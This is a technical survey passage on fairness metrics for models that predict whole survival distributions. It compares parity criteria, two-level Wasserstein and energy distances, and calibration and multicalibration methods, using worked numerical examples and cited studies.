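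The estimate depends on the classifier, though, which can reverse which of two models looks fairer. Suppose the first model's predictions are spread evenly from 30 to 40 in group A and from 20 to 50 in group B, while the second model's are spread evenly from 20 to 40 in A and from 22 to 42 in B. The true mutual information is 0.46 bits for the first model and 0.10 for the second. In a plain logistic regression, the odds of belonging to B can only rise or fall steadily with the prediction. It therefore finds no difference between the groups in the first model, where both have the same center, and a small difference in the second. A flexible classifier with enough data would get the order right, but with little data it may fit noise and find differences that don't exist.

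Another option is to assume a shape for each group's spread. The Weibull distribution is a common choice for times, with a scale λ and a shape k that controls how concentrated the times are. If both groups have the same k, the divergence is

KL(A‖B) = k · ln(λ_B/λ_A) + (λ_A/λ_B)^k − 1.

If group B's times are 20% longer, the divergence is 0.016 for k = 1 and 0.31 for k = 5 (in natural-log units). It is about 20 times as large for k = 5, even though the relative difference in times is the same, because the two groups' distributions overlap less. A Weibull curve also has at most one peak, so it can hide a split within a group between very short and very long predicted times.

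### From single numbers to curves

All of these tools work for any single number taken from a predicted distribution, such as the median or the five-year risk, but the result depends on which number is chosen. For the groups with patient P's and patient Q's survival curves, every distance is zero for five-year risk, but the KS distance is 1 for one-year risk.

Rank-based measures have an advantage for medians. Q's median is about 7.9 years if its curve is straight between the listed times, and P's is more than ten years. The KS distance is therefore 1, but without extrapolating P's curve, we can only say that the Wasserstein distance is more than two years.

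Adjusting a whole curve by applying the barycenter method at each time separately can fail completely. Take two equally large groups, each split into halves with these predictions:

| Predicted survival after | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, first half | 60% | 58% |
| Group A, second half | 70% | 40% |
| Group B, first half | 50% | 48% |
| Group B, second half | 90% | 88% |

At one year, the first half of A ranks lower in its group, so the method averages its 60% with the 50% of B's lower half and gets 55%. At two years, the same people rank higher in A, so the method averages their 58% with B's 88% and gets 73%. Their adjusted chance of surviving two years is higher than their adjusted chance of surviving one year, which is impossible. The method requires a single ranking of the people in each group, but the ranking changes over time when their survival curves cross.

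## Comparing groups when each person has a whole predicted distribution

The barycenter method fails on crossing curves because it treats survival at one year and survival at two years as unrelated numbers. A fairness metric can have the same weakness, because two groups may have the same distribution of predicted survival probabilities at every time and still contain different curves. Anyone who defines parity for predicted distributions therefore has to choose whether to compare the groups at each time separately or to compare whole curves.

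### Four kinds of parity

For single-number predictions, *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint* (2025) separates weak demographic parity, where the groups have the same average prediction, from strong demographic parity, where they have the same spread of predictions. Whole curves allow more possibilities:

- Parity of the average distribution: the groups' average survival curves agree at every time. This is what FAST, the method of Do and colleagues, aims for.
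- Parity of one summary: one number taken from each curve, such as the mean, the median or five-year survival, has the same spread in both groups.
- Parity at every time: for each t taken separately, S(t|x) has the same spread in both groups.
- Parity of the full collection: both groups contain the same mix of whole curves.

If two groups contain the same mix of curves, anything computed from a curve has the same spread in both, so parity of the full collection implies the other three. Parity at every time implies parity of the average distribution, because values with the same spread have the same average. It also implies that medians have the same spread. A person's median is at most t exactly when S(t|x) is at most 50%, so the spread of S(t|x) within a group determines the share of the group whose median is at most t. The same argument works for every other percentile, but not for the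 mean.

None of these implications holds in reverse, and the two weaker criteria, equal average curves and an equal spread of one summary, don't imply each other. Patients P and Q have the same five-year survival but different curves, so a group of P's and a group of Q's match on that summary but not on their average curves. Conversely, suppose everyone in group A has a predicted five-year survival of 50%, while half of group B has 90% and the other half 10%, and A's curve is the average of B's two curves at all other times. The average distributions are then identical, and the mutual information in FAST is zero. But a program that helps everyone with predicted five-year survival below 30% selects nobody from A and half of B. If the predictions are right, a planner can use the average curve to estimate how many events will occur in each group, but not to identify which people fall below a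 cut-off.

Parity at every time rules out that example, because any cut-off on survival at a single time then selects the same share of each group. The groups' curves can still differ. In the table below, each curve is predicted for half of its group and is linear between the listed times.

| Predicted survival after | 1 year | 1.5 years | 2 years | Chance of surviving year two after surviving year one | Average years lived out of two |
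|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, first half | 90% | 55% | 50% | 56% | 1.58 |
| Group A, second half | 60% | 55% | 10% | 17% | 1.25 |
| Group B, first half | 90% | 55% | 10% | 11% | 1.48 |
| Group B, second half | 60% | 55% | 50% | 83% | 1.35 |

At one year, half of each group has a predicted survival probability of 90% and half has 60%. At two years, half has 50% and half has 10%. All four curves meet at 55% between those times, so the spreads agree throughout that period too. The groups differ only in who has the higher probability at two years. In A, it is the people who had the higher probability at one year, and in B, it is the people who had the lower one.

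That difference can decide who gets help. Suppose the groups are equally large and a program has places for a quarter of the people. Every place goes to group A if the program picks those with the fewest predicted years out of two, but to group B if it picks those with the lowest chance of surviving the second year after surviving the first.

In a Cox model with a shared baseline, all four criteria are equivalent, because each requires the hazard multipliers to have the same distribution in every group. The summary must take a different value for each multiplier, as five-year survival does when baseline survival at five years is strictly between 0 and 100%. The choice of criterion matters for models whose curves can cross and for models with a separate baseline in each group.

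### Several times at once

*Multi-Output Distributional Fairness via Post-Processing* (2024) gives a definition close to parity of the full collection. The definition extends strong demographic parity to models that output a list of numbers for each person, and requires the list to have the same joint distribution in every group. If the list is each person's predicted survival at one and two years, the groups in the table fail this test, because half of A has the pair 90% and 50% and nobody in B does. For DeepHit, the definition becomes parity of the full collection if the list contains the predicted probabilities at all of the model's grid times.

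*Multi-Output Distributional Fairness via Post-Processing* presents a method intended for multi-task and multi-class classification and learned representations. Earlier methods ranked a group's members by a single output, which is impossible when each person has several. The new method moves each person's whole list of outputs toward a barycenter common to all groups. Survival prediction would be a new application of it.

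This also fixes the example in which adjusted survival rose from 55% at one year to 73% at two. In group A, predicted survival at one and two years was 60% and 58% for the first half and 70% and 40% for the second. In group B, it was 50% and 48% for the first half and 90% and 88% for the second. We pair each half of A with a half of B so that the squared differences, summed over both times, are as small as possible. Pairing first with first and second with second gives 2,904 in squared percentage points, while pairing them crosswise gives 2,264, so we use the crosswise pairing. Averaging within the pairs gives one curve of 75% and 73% and another of 60% and 44%, and each group has half its members on each curve. Neither curve rises, because an average of valid survival curves is always a valid survival curve.

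### A distance between collections of curves

To measure how far two groups are from parity of the full collection, one can use the Wasserstein distance twice. The inner distance compares two people. For event times it is the area between their survival curves,

d(x, x′) = ∫ |S(t|x) − S(t|x′)| dt,

and its unit is years if t is in years. The outer distance pairs the members of one group with the members of the other so that the average d within pairs is as small as possible, and that smallest average is the distance between the groups. (If the groups differ in size, one person can be split among several partners.)

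For the four curves in the table, the best pairing matches A's first half with B's first half and A's second half with B's second half. The curves in each pair are identical for a year and a half and then separate, with an area of 0.1 years between them. The other pairing gives 0.225 years. The distance between the groups is therefore 0.1 years, or about five weeks, even though every comparison at a single time gives zero.

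*Hierarchical Integral Probability Metrics* (Catalano and Lavenant, 2024) studies this two-level distance under the name "Wasserstein over Wasserstein". Other researchers have used it to compare documents and datasets. It is zero only when the two collections are the same, and it is never smaller than the ordinary Wasserstein distance between the groups' average distributions.

A case with normal distributions shows how different the two can be. Suppose a model predicts a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2 for everyone in group A. In group B, each person's predicted distribution has variance 1, and the predicted means θ are themselves spread normally around 0 with variance 1. The average distribution is normal with mean 0 and variance 2 in both groups, so parity of the average distribution holds exactly. For the two-level distance, it is convenient to average squared distances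 and take the root at the end, which is called order 2. The squared distance between two normal distributions is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. Between someone in A and someone in B with mean θ, that is

θ² + (√2 − 1)².

Everyone in A has the same distribution, so the pairing makes no difference. The average of θ² is 1 and the average squared distance is 1.17, so the two-level distance is the square root of 1.17, about 1.08. If the distances are not squared, the two-level distance is 0.86.

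In this example, the model has more information about group B, so it can distinguish between B's members, while it gives everyone in A the same vague prediction. Shuffling features among some of one group's records, as Sonabend and colleagues did to imitate poor data, would probably have a similar effect. A large two-level distance may therefore indicate poor data in one group. Collecting better data would be one way to reduce the distance. Discarding the extra information about B would also reduce it, but would help nobody.

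When curves never cross, the area between any two is the difference in average years lived up to the horizon, so the two-level distance equals the ordinary Wasserstein distance between the groups' distributions of that average. When curves cross, the two-level distance can be much larger than this Wasserstein distance. For example, P and Q differ by only 0.2 in average years lived out of ten, but the area between their curves is 1.17 years.

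### Computing and estimating it

Computing the two-level distance exactly requires calculating d for every pair of people from different groups and then solving the pairing problem. With 1,000 people in each group, there are a million inner distances to calculate. The time needed to solve the pairing problem grows slightly faster than the cube of the group size, so doubling both groups makes it take more than eight times as long.

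Estimating it from a sample is harder. Catalano and Lavenant prove that in a bad case, a very rich random mixture of distributions, the error falls more slowly than any power of the number of distributions sampled. Estimation should be easier for curves from a survival model that vary in only a few ways, such as how high the risk is and how early it comes, though nobody seems to have checked.

They propose a different distance that is easier to estimate. It is based on functions of the event time that change by at most one unit per year, such as the number of years lived up to some limit. Each function has an expected value under each person's predicted distribution, and the ordinary Wasserstein distance measures how far apart the two groups' expected values are. The new distance is the largest Wasserstein distance that any such function can give. For outcomes on a bounded interval, such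 as event times up to a fixed horizon, the estimation error shrinks like one over the square root of the sample size, so four times as many people halve the error.

Catalano and Lavenant show that the new distance also detects every difference between collections, and that it is never smaller than the distance between the averages and never larger than the two-level distance. In the table of four curves, the payoff "years lived out of two" already gives 0.1. The two-level distance is also 0.1, so the new distance must be 0.1.

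This version has a natural interpretation for fairness, because the payoff that gives the largest value identifies the summary on which the groups differ most. But the search for that payoff uses gradient ascent and may stop at one that gives a smaller value. The result would then be too low and make the model look fairer than it is. FAST's second network has the same risk.

### Equal means, unequal uncertainty

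Suppose a model predicts a normal distribution for each person's time to an event. Every distribution has a mean of ten years, but the standard deviation is one year in group A and three years in group B. The predicted means and medians are the same in both groups, but the predicted chance of an event before year seven is about 0.1% in A and 16% in B. The two-level distance of order 2 between the groups is two years, the difference in standard deviations.

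Reporting an interval along with the mean does not always reveal such a difference. *FairlyUncertain* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2024) shows two distributions of exam scores, one for a student in a stable home and one for a student in an unstable home. The distributions have the same mean and 80% interval, but their standard deviations differ a lot because the remaining 20% of the probability is spread differently.

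Published fairness measures do address uncertainty, mostly for yes/no predictions. Kuzucu, Cheong and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty as a Fairness Measure*, call a model fair if its average uncertainty is the same in every group. They train a neural network that has a distribution over its own weights, draw M versions of it, and split the uncertainty about each person into two parts. If version m gives the probability p_m and the average over versions is p̄, then for one class

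- epistemic uncertainty is the average of (p_m − p̄)², which reflects how much the versions disagree and which more data can reduce;
- aleatoric uncertainty is the average of p_m(1 − p_m), which reflects noise in the outcome itself.

If all versions of the model give one person 50%, the epistemic part is 0 and the aleatoric part is 0.25. If half the versions give another person 10% and half give 90%, the epistemic part is 0.16 and the aleatoric part is 0.09. Both people have a predicted probability of 50%, so no metric that uses only predicted distributions can distinguish them. An auditor needs access to several versions of the model to measure epistemic uncertainty.

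The two parts always add up to p̄(1 − p̄), so a group in which everyone has a 20% risk has the same total uncertainty as a group in which everyone has an 80% risk. Kuzucu and colleagues recognize that equal uncertainty doesn't imply equal predictions, or the reverse, and illustrate both cases with synthetic data. They recommend looking at both uncertainty and predictions.

Comparing uncertainty adds more information for event times, because a predicted distribution can widen without its mean changing. The variance of a group's average distribution is the average predicted variance plus the variance of the predicted means. In the normal example above, that is 2 + 0 in group A and 1 + 1 in group B. Comparing average uncertainty would detect this difference, which comparing average distributions misses. But average uncertainty would still be equal if everyone in one group had a variance of 2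 while half of the other group had 1 and half had 3, so comparing it would miss that difference.

Predictions are often more uncertain for one group than another because the model had less training data for that group. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) found that, in an income dataset, predictions were most uncertain for women earning at least $50,000, who were underrepresented in the training data. Predictions for these women were also the most sensitive to random choices during training. Because income is the outcome being predicted, this result applies to women with high incomes, not to women in general.

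Researchers disagree about how far to trust a measured difference in uncertainty. Kuzucu and colleagues argue that uncertainty is hard to manipulate because it is largely fixed for a given model and dataset. Rosenblatt and Witter point out that uncertainty estimates can change substantially with settings that developers choose, such as a model's depth. On yes/no tasks, they found that the estimates were fairly stable for models that learned probabilities directly from the likelihood, but not for some of the more elaborate methods that combine many models. An auditor could retrain the model with slightly different settings to see whether the difference between groups persists.

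Rosenblatt and Witter also tested withholding the most uncertain predictions, which reduced errors but not the imbalance in outcomes between groups. For regression, they propose "Uncertainty-Aware Statistical Parity", a version of demographic parity for models that output an uncertainty estimate with each prediction. They found that good uncertainty estimates improved this measure even without a fairness penalty. When predicted distributions are normal, their means and standard deviations fully determine them, so requiring the same joint distribution of these two numbers in each group would amount to parity of the full collection of predicted distributions.

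### Comparing groups without pairing people

Energy and kernel methods avoid the pairing problem by averaging over all pairs. For groups A and B, the energy distance is

E = 2 · (average d between A and B) − (average d within A) − (average d within B),

where each average is over two independent random draws, which may be the same person. If the groups contain the same curves, people are on average as far from members of the other group as from members of their own, and E is zero.

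The kernel version represents each curve as a point in a space with many dimensions and compares the groups' average points. Sejdinovic, Gretton and colleagues (2012), in *Hypothesis Testing Using Pairwise Distances and Associated Kernels*, proved that the two approaches are equivalent for a large class of distances. They also worked out which of these distances detect every difference. This matters here because the most natural distance between survival curves does not. The results for the four curves in the table are:

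| Distance between two curves | Average between A and B | Average within A | Average within B | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area between the curves, in years | 0.1625 | 0.1625 | 0.1625 | 0 |
| Squared Euclidean distance, survival at 1 and 2 years | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Euclidean distance, survival at 1 and 2 years | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

With the area, E is a sum of separate comparisons at each time, so it can detect only violations of parity at individual times. The two-level distance uses the same area but still detects the difference, because it must match each person's whole curve to one partner. With the squared Euclidean distance, E depends only on the groups' average curves. The ordinary Euclidean distance takes a root after combining the times, which makes E sensitive to how the values at different times go together.

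Rustamov and Majumdar (2020), in *Intrinsic Sliced Wasserstein Distances for Comparing Collections of Probability Distributions*, test for differences between group averages because they consider a test for any difference at all hard to interpret. Their work also shows that a group has more than one kind of average. One kind averages the members' probabilities at each time, as FAST does. Another averages their percentiles, taking the mean of everyone's 10th percentile, of everyone's median, and so on. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) makes the same distinction between a collapsed mixture (averaged probabilities) and a Wasserstein barycenter (averaged percentiles).

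Two groups can match under one kind of average and differ under the other. In the earlier normal example, averaging probabilities gives the same result for both groups, but averaging percentiles gives a standard deviation of 1.41 in group A and 1 in group B. Suppose instead that everyone has a normal distribution with variance 1, and that the mean is 0 for everyone in A, −1 for half of B and 1 for the other half. Averaging percentiles then gives mean 0 and variance 1 in both groups, but averaging probabilities gives a variance of 1 in A and 2 in B.

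The main advantages of energy and kernel methods are that they need little computation and are easy to test, but the main drawback is that E is harder to explain to hospital staff than a figure like "0.1 years".

### Time scale, horizon and tails

Switching from years to days only multiplies the two-level distance by 365, but switching to the logarithm of time can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose one model confidently predicts an event after one month for group A and three months for group B, while another predicts ten years for A and eleven for B. The second model has the larger difference between groups in ordinary time (12 months against 2), but the first has the larger difference on a logarithmic scale (1.10 against 0.10). The right scale depends on whether an extra month matters more to someone with little time left.

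The choice of times plays the same role for a list of survival probabilities. Euclidean distance weights each listed time equally, so if the list has eleven monthly values in the first year and one value per year afterwards, the distance mostly measures early differences. The area between the survival curves weights each difference by how long it lasts.

The distance also depends on the horizon. For a group with P's curve and a group with Q's, the two-level distance is 0.49 years over the first five years and 1.17 over ten. Removing the horizon would require knowing what happens after the data run out at year ten, when P's curve is at 62% and Q's is at 35%. Most of the distance would then come from an assumption, since the unseen part adds 2.7 years if the hazard for both groups is 10% per year after year ten, and 5.4 years if it is 5%. A fixed horizon is safer, but it needs to be reported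 with the metric because the metric treats everyone who reaches the horizon as the same.

De Vos, Van Belle and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-Centric Fairness*, suggest a principle for such choices. They measure parity only where decisions are likely to fall. For risk scores between 0 and 1 they use

∫_τ^1 |F_A(r) − F_B(r)| dr,

where F_A(r) is the share of group A with a score of at most r, and τ is the lowest cut-off anyone would use. With τ = 0 this is the ordinary Wasserstein distance. They keep a range of cut-offs because budgets change and a single cut-off would soon be out of date. In the example where A has 50% survival and B is split between 90% and 10%, the full distance is 0.40 and the part above a risk of 70% is 0.10. The smaller number is not reassuring, since it covers exactly the people the program would select.

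For curves, the same idea would mean choosing the times and risk levels at which someone acts. This would limit the metric to relevant differences, but it would miss differences that would matter if the program's rules changed. Charpentier and colleagues noted this risk for parity at chosen thresholds.

The choice of distance also determines whether less certain predictions appear fairer. Suppose two groups' predictions are normal with means one year apart. If the standard deviation in both groups rises from one year to three, the largest gap between the cumulative curves falls from 0.38 to 0.13, and FAST's mutual information also falls, but the Wasserstein distance stays at one year. A developer could therefore improve a model's score on FAST's measure by making every prediction less certain.

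### Small groups and significance tests

Random sampling makes the two-level distance positive even when there is no real difference between the populations. Suppose that in each of two populations, half the people have P's curve and half have Q's. In samples of ten people per group, the number with P's curve will usually differ between the groups, and the expected two-level distance over ten years is about 0.2 years. With 1,000 people per group, it is about 0.02 years. The real difference in the table of four curves was 0.1 years, which would be too small to distinguish from sampling noise with groups of ten. A larger variety of curves makes the problem worse.

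A permutation test accounts for this. *Testing for the Equality of two Distributions on High Dimensional Object Spaces* (2017) describes such a test for the energy distance. Shuffling the group labels doesn't change the distances between people, so the energy test computes them only once. The two-level distance requires a new pairing for every shuffle.

The test should use people who were not in the training data. It checks only whether this particular model gives the two populations different collections of curves, and does not account for how the curves might change if someone retrained the model. With many thousands of people, it will also detect differences too small to matter, so the size of the distance should accompany the p-value.

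### Published metrics and untested ones

No published fairness study appears to use the two-level distance. Recent work in fair regression, such as Wang and colleagues' approximate parity, still uses Wasserstein distances between groups of single numbers, one for each person.

The same seems to be true of Fréchet regression, a method for predicting a whole distribution from a person's features. *Wasserstein Transfer Learning* (2025) describes it as finding the distribution with the smallest expected squared Wasserstein distance to the outcomes of people with those features. Zhou and Müller (2024), in *Wasserstein-Kaplan-Meier Survival Regression*, extend this line of work to survival curves to adjust them for factors such as age and gender. An auditor could instead treat a model's predicted curves as the outcomes and group membership as a feature. If group membership were the only feature,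 the regression would compare the groups' averaged percentiles and miss the differences in mix that those averages hide.

*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) gives a more general framework, in which a model is fair if its predictions stay stable when the makeup of the population changes. If a model accepts 80% of one group and 40% of another, its overall acceptance rate falls from 80% to 40% as the population shifts from the first group to the second, and that drop is the usual parity gap. The basic definition applies to any kind of prediction, as long as the distance between two predictions can be measured. With predicted distributions and the two-level distance, the largest possible change would be the two-level distance between the groups. Taturyan and colleagues work out the group criteria only for yes/no predictions.

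| What to compare between groups | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Average survival curves | Published and tested on survival data by Do and colleagues |
| Spread of one summary | Published for regression; direct to apply to medians or five-year survival |
| Spread of survival at every time separately | Follows from the definitions |
| Joint spread of survival at chosen times | Definition published for multi-output models; survival would be a new use |
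| Average predicted uncertainty | Published for yes/no predictions by Kuzucu and colleagues |
| Two-level Wasserstein distance | Published outside fairness; fairness use follows from the definitions |
| Energy or kernel distance between collections of curves | Published outside fairness as a statistical test |
| Averaged percentiles, or Fréchet regression on group | Published outside fairness; fairness use follows from the definitions |

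## 2018 to 2026: whether predicted distributions are equally reliable across groups

No distance between groups' predictions can show whether the predictions are equally reliable in each group. Suppose a model gives patient P's survival curve to half the people in group A and half the people in group B, and gives everyone else patient Q's curve. The two groups have the same mix of curves, so the two-level distance is zero. Both curves predict 70% survival at five years, but 70% of people in group A and only 50% in group B survive that long. A doctor who relies on the predictions would overestimate five-year survival in group B by 20 percentage points.

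Calibration is not a prediction-based metric, because measuring it requires observed outcomes. It still matters for prediction-based metrics, because a model often can't satisfy both calibration and parity.

### Checking curves against event times

Each patient has a whole predicted curve but only one event time, so nobody can check a single curve on its own. D-calibration, the measure that hardly responded when Sonabend and colleagues damaged one group's data, gets around this with the probability integral transform, which is each patient's predicted survival probability at the time of the event:

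U = S(T|x).

If patient P has the event after two years, U is 0.76, the predicted probability of surviving that long. P's curve drops from 100% to 80% in the first year, so it gives a 20% chance of an event in that year. If the curve is correct, U therefore has a 20% chance of falling between 0.8 and 1. The same reasoning applies to any correct curve and any part of the range, so the values of U from all patients should form a flat histogram.

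*Conformalized Survival Distributions* (2024) distinguishes this check from two simpler ones. Single-time calibration compares predicted and actual survival at one time, such as five years. Kaplan–Meier calibration compares the average predicted survival curve with the Kaplan–Meier curve, which estimates actual survival.

The average predicted curve can be right even when the histogram of U is not. Suppose half the patients follow P's curve and half follow Q's, but the model swaps the two curves. The average predicted curve is still correct at every time. But the patients in early danger are predicted to follow Q's curve, which hardly falls in the first year, so about 10% of the values of U land in the top 3% of the range.

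Conversely, a group's histogram can be flat even when its predicted survival at a given time is wrong. Suppose half the group has the event at a steady pace during the first five years, and the other half during the next five. The model gives everyone a 50% chance of an event in the first five years, spread evenly. It spreads the other 50% evenly over years five to ten for the late half, but over years five to twenty for the early half. The histogram is flat because the predicted survival probabilities at the time of the event fill the range from 0.5 to 1 for the early half and from 0 to 0.5 for the late half. But the average predicted ten-year survival is 17%, although nobody in the group survives ten years.

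Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, rank such definitions by strength. The strongest, auto-calibration, requires that among people given the same curve, events follow that curve. It would catch both errors above. But a flexible model gives almost everyone a different curve, so too few people share one to compare their outcomes with it. Resin and colleagues consider auto-calibration hard to check for anything but yes/no outcomes.

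Censoring weakens the histogram check. For a censored patient, we know only that U is below the predicted survival at the censoring time, and the standard method spreads the patient evenly over that range. Someone with P's curve who leaves after five years, when predicted survival is 0.7, counts as a seventh of a patient in each of the seven bins below 0.7. Spreading patients evenly assumes that the model is calibrated, which is what the check is supposed to test. If everyone left on the first day, the histogram would be flat for any model, so a model can look better calibrated than it is for a group with heavy censoring.

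### Calibration in many overlapping groups

A flat histogram for the whole population can hide opposite errors in different groups. *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (Zhao, Ma and Ermon, 2020) gives an extreme case in which the outcome is always below the predicted median for men and always above it for women. Half of all outcomes are still below the predicted median, as they should be. *Toward Conditional Distribution Calibration in Survival Prediction* (Qi, Yu and Greiner, 2024) has a similar example with six survival curves. Two of the six values of U fall in each third of the range, but one of the two groups has none in the top third.

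The obvious remedy is to require a flat histogram in each group, but the choice of groups matters because a model can be calibrated for broad groups and still be wrong for their subgroups. Suppose a model predicts a 30% risk for everyone, while the actual risk is 20% for younger women and older men and 40% for older women and younger men. If the four subgroups are equally large, the model is calibrated for women, men, younger people and older people, but its predictions are off by ten percentage points in all four subgroups.

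Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration in 2018 to deal with this. For a yes/no outcome Y and a predicted probability f(x), it requires

E[Y | f(x) = v, x in G] = v

for every predicted value v and every group G on a list, and the groups can overlap. Their algorithm looks for a group and a predicted value where the average outcome is off, shifts the predictions for those people, and starts again. Each shift lowers the squared error, so the search eventually ends.

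### The conflict with parity

Group calibration and demographic parity conflict for average survival curves, as they do for single scores. If each group's average predicted survival m(t) matches its actual survival K(t), then the average predictions can be equal across groups (m_A = m_B) only if the groups' actual survival is also equal (K_A = K_B).

Suppose actual ten-year survival is 0.80 in group A and 0.86 in group B. Under parity, both groups have the same average prediction m, and

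|m − 0.80| + |m − 0.86| ≥ 0.06.

The errors therefore add up to at least six percentage points, however good the model is. Any m between 0.80 and 0.86 gives this minimum, and the choice of m only determines how the error is split between the groups. Minimizing squared error over the whole population gives the larger group the smaller error. If A makes up 20% of the population, the best m is 0.848, which is 4.8 points too high for A and 1.2 too low for B. If a developer accepts partial parity, with averages that differ by d, the minimum total falls to 0.06 − d.

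Stricter kinds of parity don't help, because parity at every time and parity of the full collection both imply equal averages. Auto-calibration doesn't help either, because it implies correct averages. Flat histograms are the exception, because a histogram can be flat even when the average curve is wrong, as in the group with 17% predicted survival. Two groups can therefore have identical predictions and flat histograms but different actual survival, which is a reason not to rely on the histogram alone.

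In the Framingham heart data, requiring equal average predictions for men and women causes errors that total about 15 points. This conflict between equal predictions and calibration can't explain much of the calibration that FAST lost on FLChain, because men and women in that dataset died at similar rates.

When two groups have the same actual survival, a model can satisfy both calibration and parity of the average predicted distribution. Parity of the full collection of predicted distributions may still require discarding information about whichever group the data describe better.

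While FAST enforces the parity side of the conflict, *In-Training Multicalibrated Survival Analysis for Healthcare via Constrained Optimization* (Suttaket and Kok, 2025) introduces GRADUATE, a method that enforces calibration within groups. It trains a neural network to fit the data while keeping each group's average predicted curve close to that group's Kaplan–Meier curve. The experiments use up to 25 groups, which can overlap. Setting a penalty weight for each group by hand would be impractical, so the algorithm raises a group's weight whenever its average predicted curve is too far from its Kaplan–Meier curve. On three medical datasets, Suttaket and Kok report better calibration than four other methods, both overall and within groups, and the best balance between calibration and ranking.

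They call this multicalibration, but the condition is weaker than the 2018 definition because it doesn't separate people by their predictions. A model that swapped P's and Q's curves within every group would still satisfy the condition.

### Features that allow multicalibration

One way to make the problem easier is to calibrate selected features of each predicted distribution, such as its mean or median. *Moment Multicalibration for Uncertainty Estimation* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2020) shows that this doesn't work for the variance. If two people's outcomes are certain, 0 for one and 1 for the other, the correct variance for each is 0. A calibration check pools everyone with a predicted variance of 0 and computes the variance of their outcomes. For these two people the result is 0.25, so the correct predictions fail the check.

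Other predictions fail too. Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties*, consider three groups: each of the two people alone, and both together. For each one-person group, the predicted variance must be 0. But if both predictions are 0, the predicted variance for the combined group must be 0.25.

Jung and colleagues solve this by predicting the mean as well and pooling only people who share both predictions. When everyone in a pool has the same mean, the pool's variance is the average of the individual variances, so correct predictions pass. The two people in the example have different means, so they are never pooled together. Correcting the means changes the pools used for the variances, and vice versa, so the algorithm alternates between the two. Jung and colleagues prove that it needs only a few rounds.

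The calibrated variances have two uses. If the features predict the outcome poorly in some group, its members will have higher predicted variances, which can alert an auditor to poor data. The mean and variance also give a prediction interval that is valid in every sufficiently large group, whatever the shape of the distribution. This interval is wider than one that assumes a normal distribution. At 90% coverage, it extends 3.2 standard deviations on either side of the mean instead of 1.6.

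*The Scope of Multicalibration* (Noarov and Roth, 2023) shows that, under mild technical conditions, multicalibration is possible for a continuous feature of a distribution exactly when the feature is elicitable, meaning that it minimizes some average loss. The mean minimizes squared error, and the median minimizes absolute error. Equivalently, mixing distributions that share a value of the feature must always produce a distribution with that same value. Two distributions with a median of ten years always mix to one with a median of ten years, but two with the same variance can mix to one with a larger variance. Conditional value at risk, the average over a given share of the worst outcomes, also can't be multicalibrated alone, but it can be multicalibrated jointly with the corresponding percentile.

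Most of the usual summaries of a survival curve satisfy the rule. Survival at a fixed time and average years lived up to a horizon are both means, and the median is a quantile. But the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles, a natural measure of uncertainty, does not satisfy the rule, for the same reason that the variance does not.

Calibrating several features together takes a lot of data. Lu and colleagues give the example of hospital stays, where two groups of patients may have the same mean and variance but one has a few patients who stay far longer than expected. Capturing this requires a third feature, the skewness. They prove that for k such features, each defined relative to the ones before it, the number of people needed for a calibration error of ε grows like

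ε^−(k+2),

apart from logarithmic factors. Halving the error therefore takes about 16 times as many people for the mean and variance, and 32 times as many if skewness is included. Earlier work that they cite gives the same exponent for a list of k means. Survival at ten chosen times is a list of ten means, so halving the error would take about 4,000 times as many people. These are worst cases, but pooling people by their entire curve looks hopeless for most medical datasets.

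### Calibration for each individual

Zhao and colleagues went further and asked for calibration for every individual, so that no group could be poorly calibrated, including groups nobody had thought to check. No test can establish this for an ordinary model, because each person has only one outcome and the data can't rule out that it was certain to happen. If it was certain, U takes a single value for that person, which puts its distribution at least 0.25 from uniform in Wasserstein distance.

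Zhao and colleagues get around this by randomizing the predictions. The model draws a random number r between 0 and 1 for each forecast, and the predicted distribution depends on r as well as on the features. If someone's event will certainly happen in year six, an ordinary model puts year six at a fixed percentile of that person's distribution, such as the 40th. A randomized model might put it at the 10th percentile in one draw and the 70th in another, and over many draws year six should fall at every percentile equally often. To train the model to do this, they penalize the difference between r and the percentile of the observed outcome. Very wide distributions can keep this penalty low while predicting almost nothing, so the training objective also rewards a good fit.

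A model that is approximately calibrated for nearly every person is also approximately calibrated within every large group. For example, if calibration error is within a given tolerance for all but 1% of people, then in any group that makes up at least 20% of the population, the error exceeds that tolerance by at most 0.05.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on crime rates in US communities. Putting more weight on individual calibration improved calibration for the worst-calibrated fifth of the test data, but made predictions less precise. Recalibrating an ordinary model after training improved its calibration overall, but only slightly for the worst-calibrated groups. Without that recalibration, the ordinary model did worst on communities with above-median shares of both Black residents and small homes.

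They also simulated a bank that approves customers whose predicted chance of being unqualified is at most 25%. If customers apply at random, overall calibration guarantees that at most a quarter of approvals go to unqualified people. The guarantee fails if the people who apply are those the model overrates. Individual calibration reduced the bank's earnings when customers applied at random, but increased them when customers exploited the model's mistakes.

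Randomization is a drawback for fairness because two identical patients can get different predictions, and so can one patient who comes back the next day. Averaging many draws would fix this but would also remove the guarantee. Zhao and colleagues say the method works best when the features almost determine the outcome and the uncertainty comes from limitations of the model. These conditions rarely hold for survival times.

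### Equal coverage of prediction intervals

A more modest aim is to give each person an interval that contains the outcome 90% of the time in every group. Romano and colleagues proposed this criterion, equalized coverage, in *With Malice Towards None* (2019). Their method builds on conformal prediction, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the outcomes of people it was not trained on, then makes the intervals wide enough to cover the desired share of outcomes. Doing this separately in each group guarantees at least 90% coverage in each, even if the model is poor. A group needs at least nine such people for a finite 90% interval and 19 for a 95% interval.

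Coverage doesn't measure an interval's width. If the model is worse for one group, that group's intervals will be wider and less informative. In *HappyMap*, Deng, Dwork and Zhang (2023) point out that an interval from minus infinity to infinity satisfies the original criterion for everyone. Requiring exactly 90% coverage doesn't solve this, because a model could give an infinite interval to a random 90% of people and an empty one to the rest.

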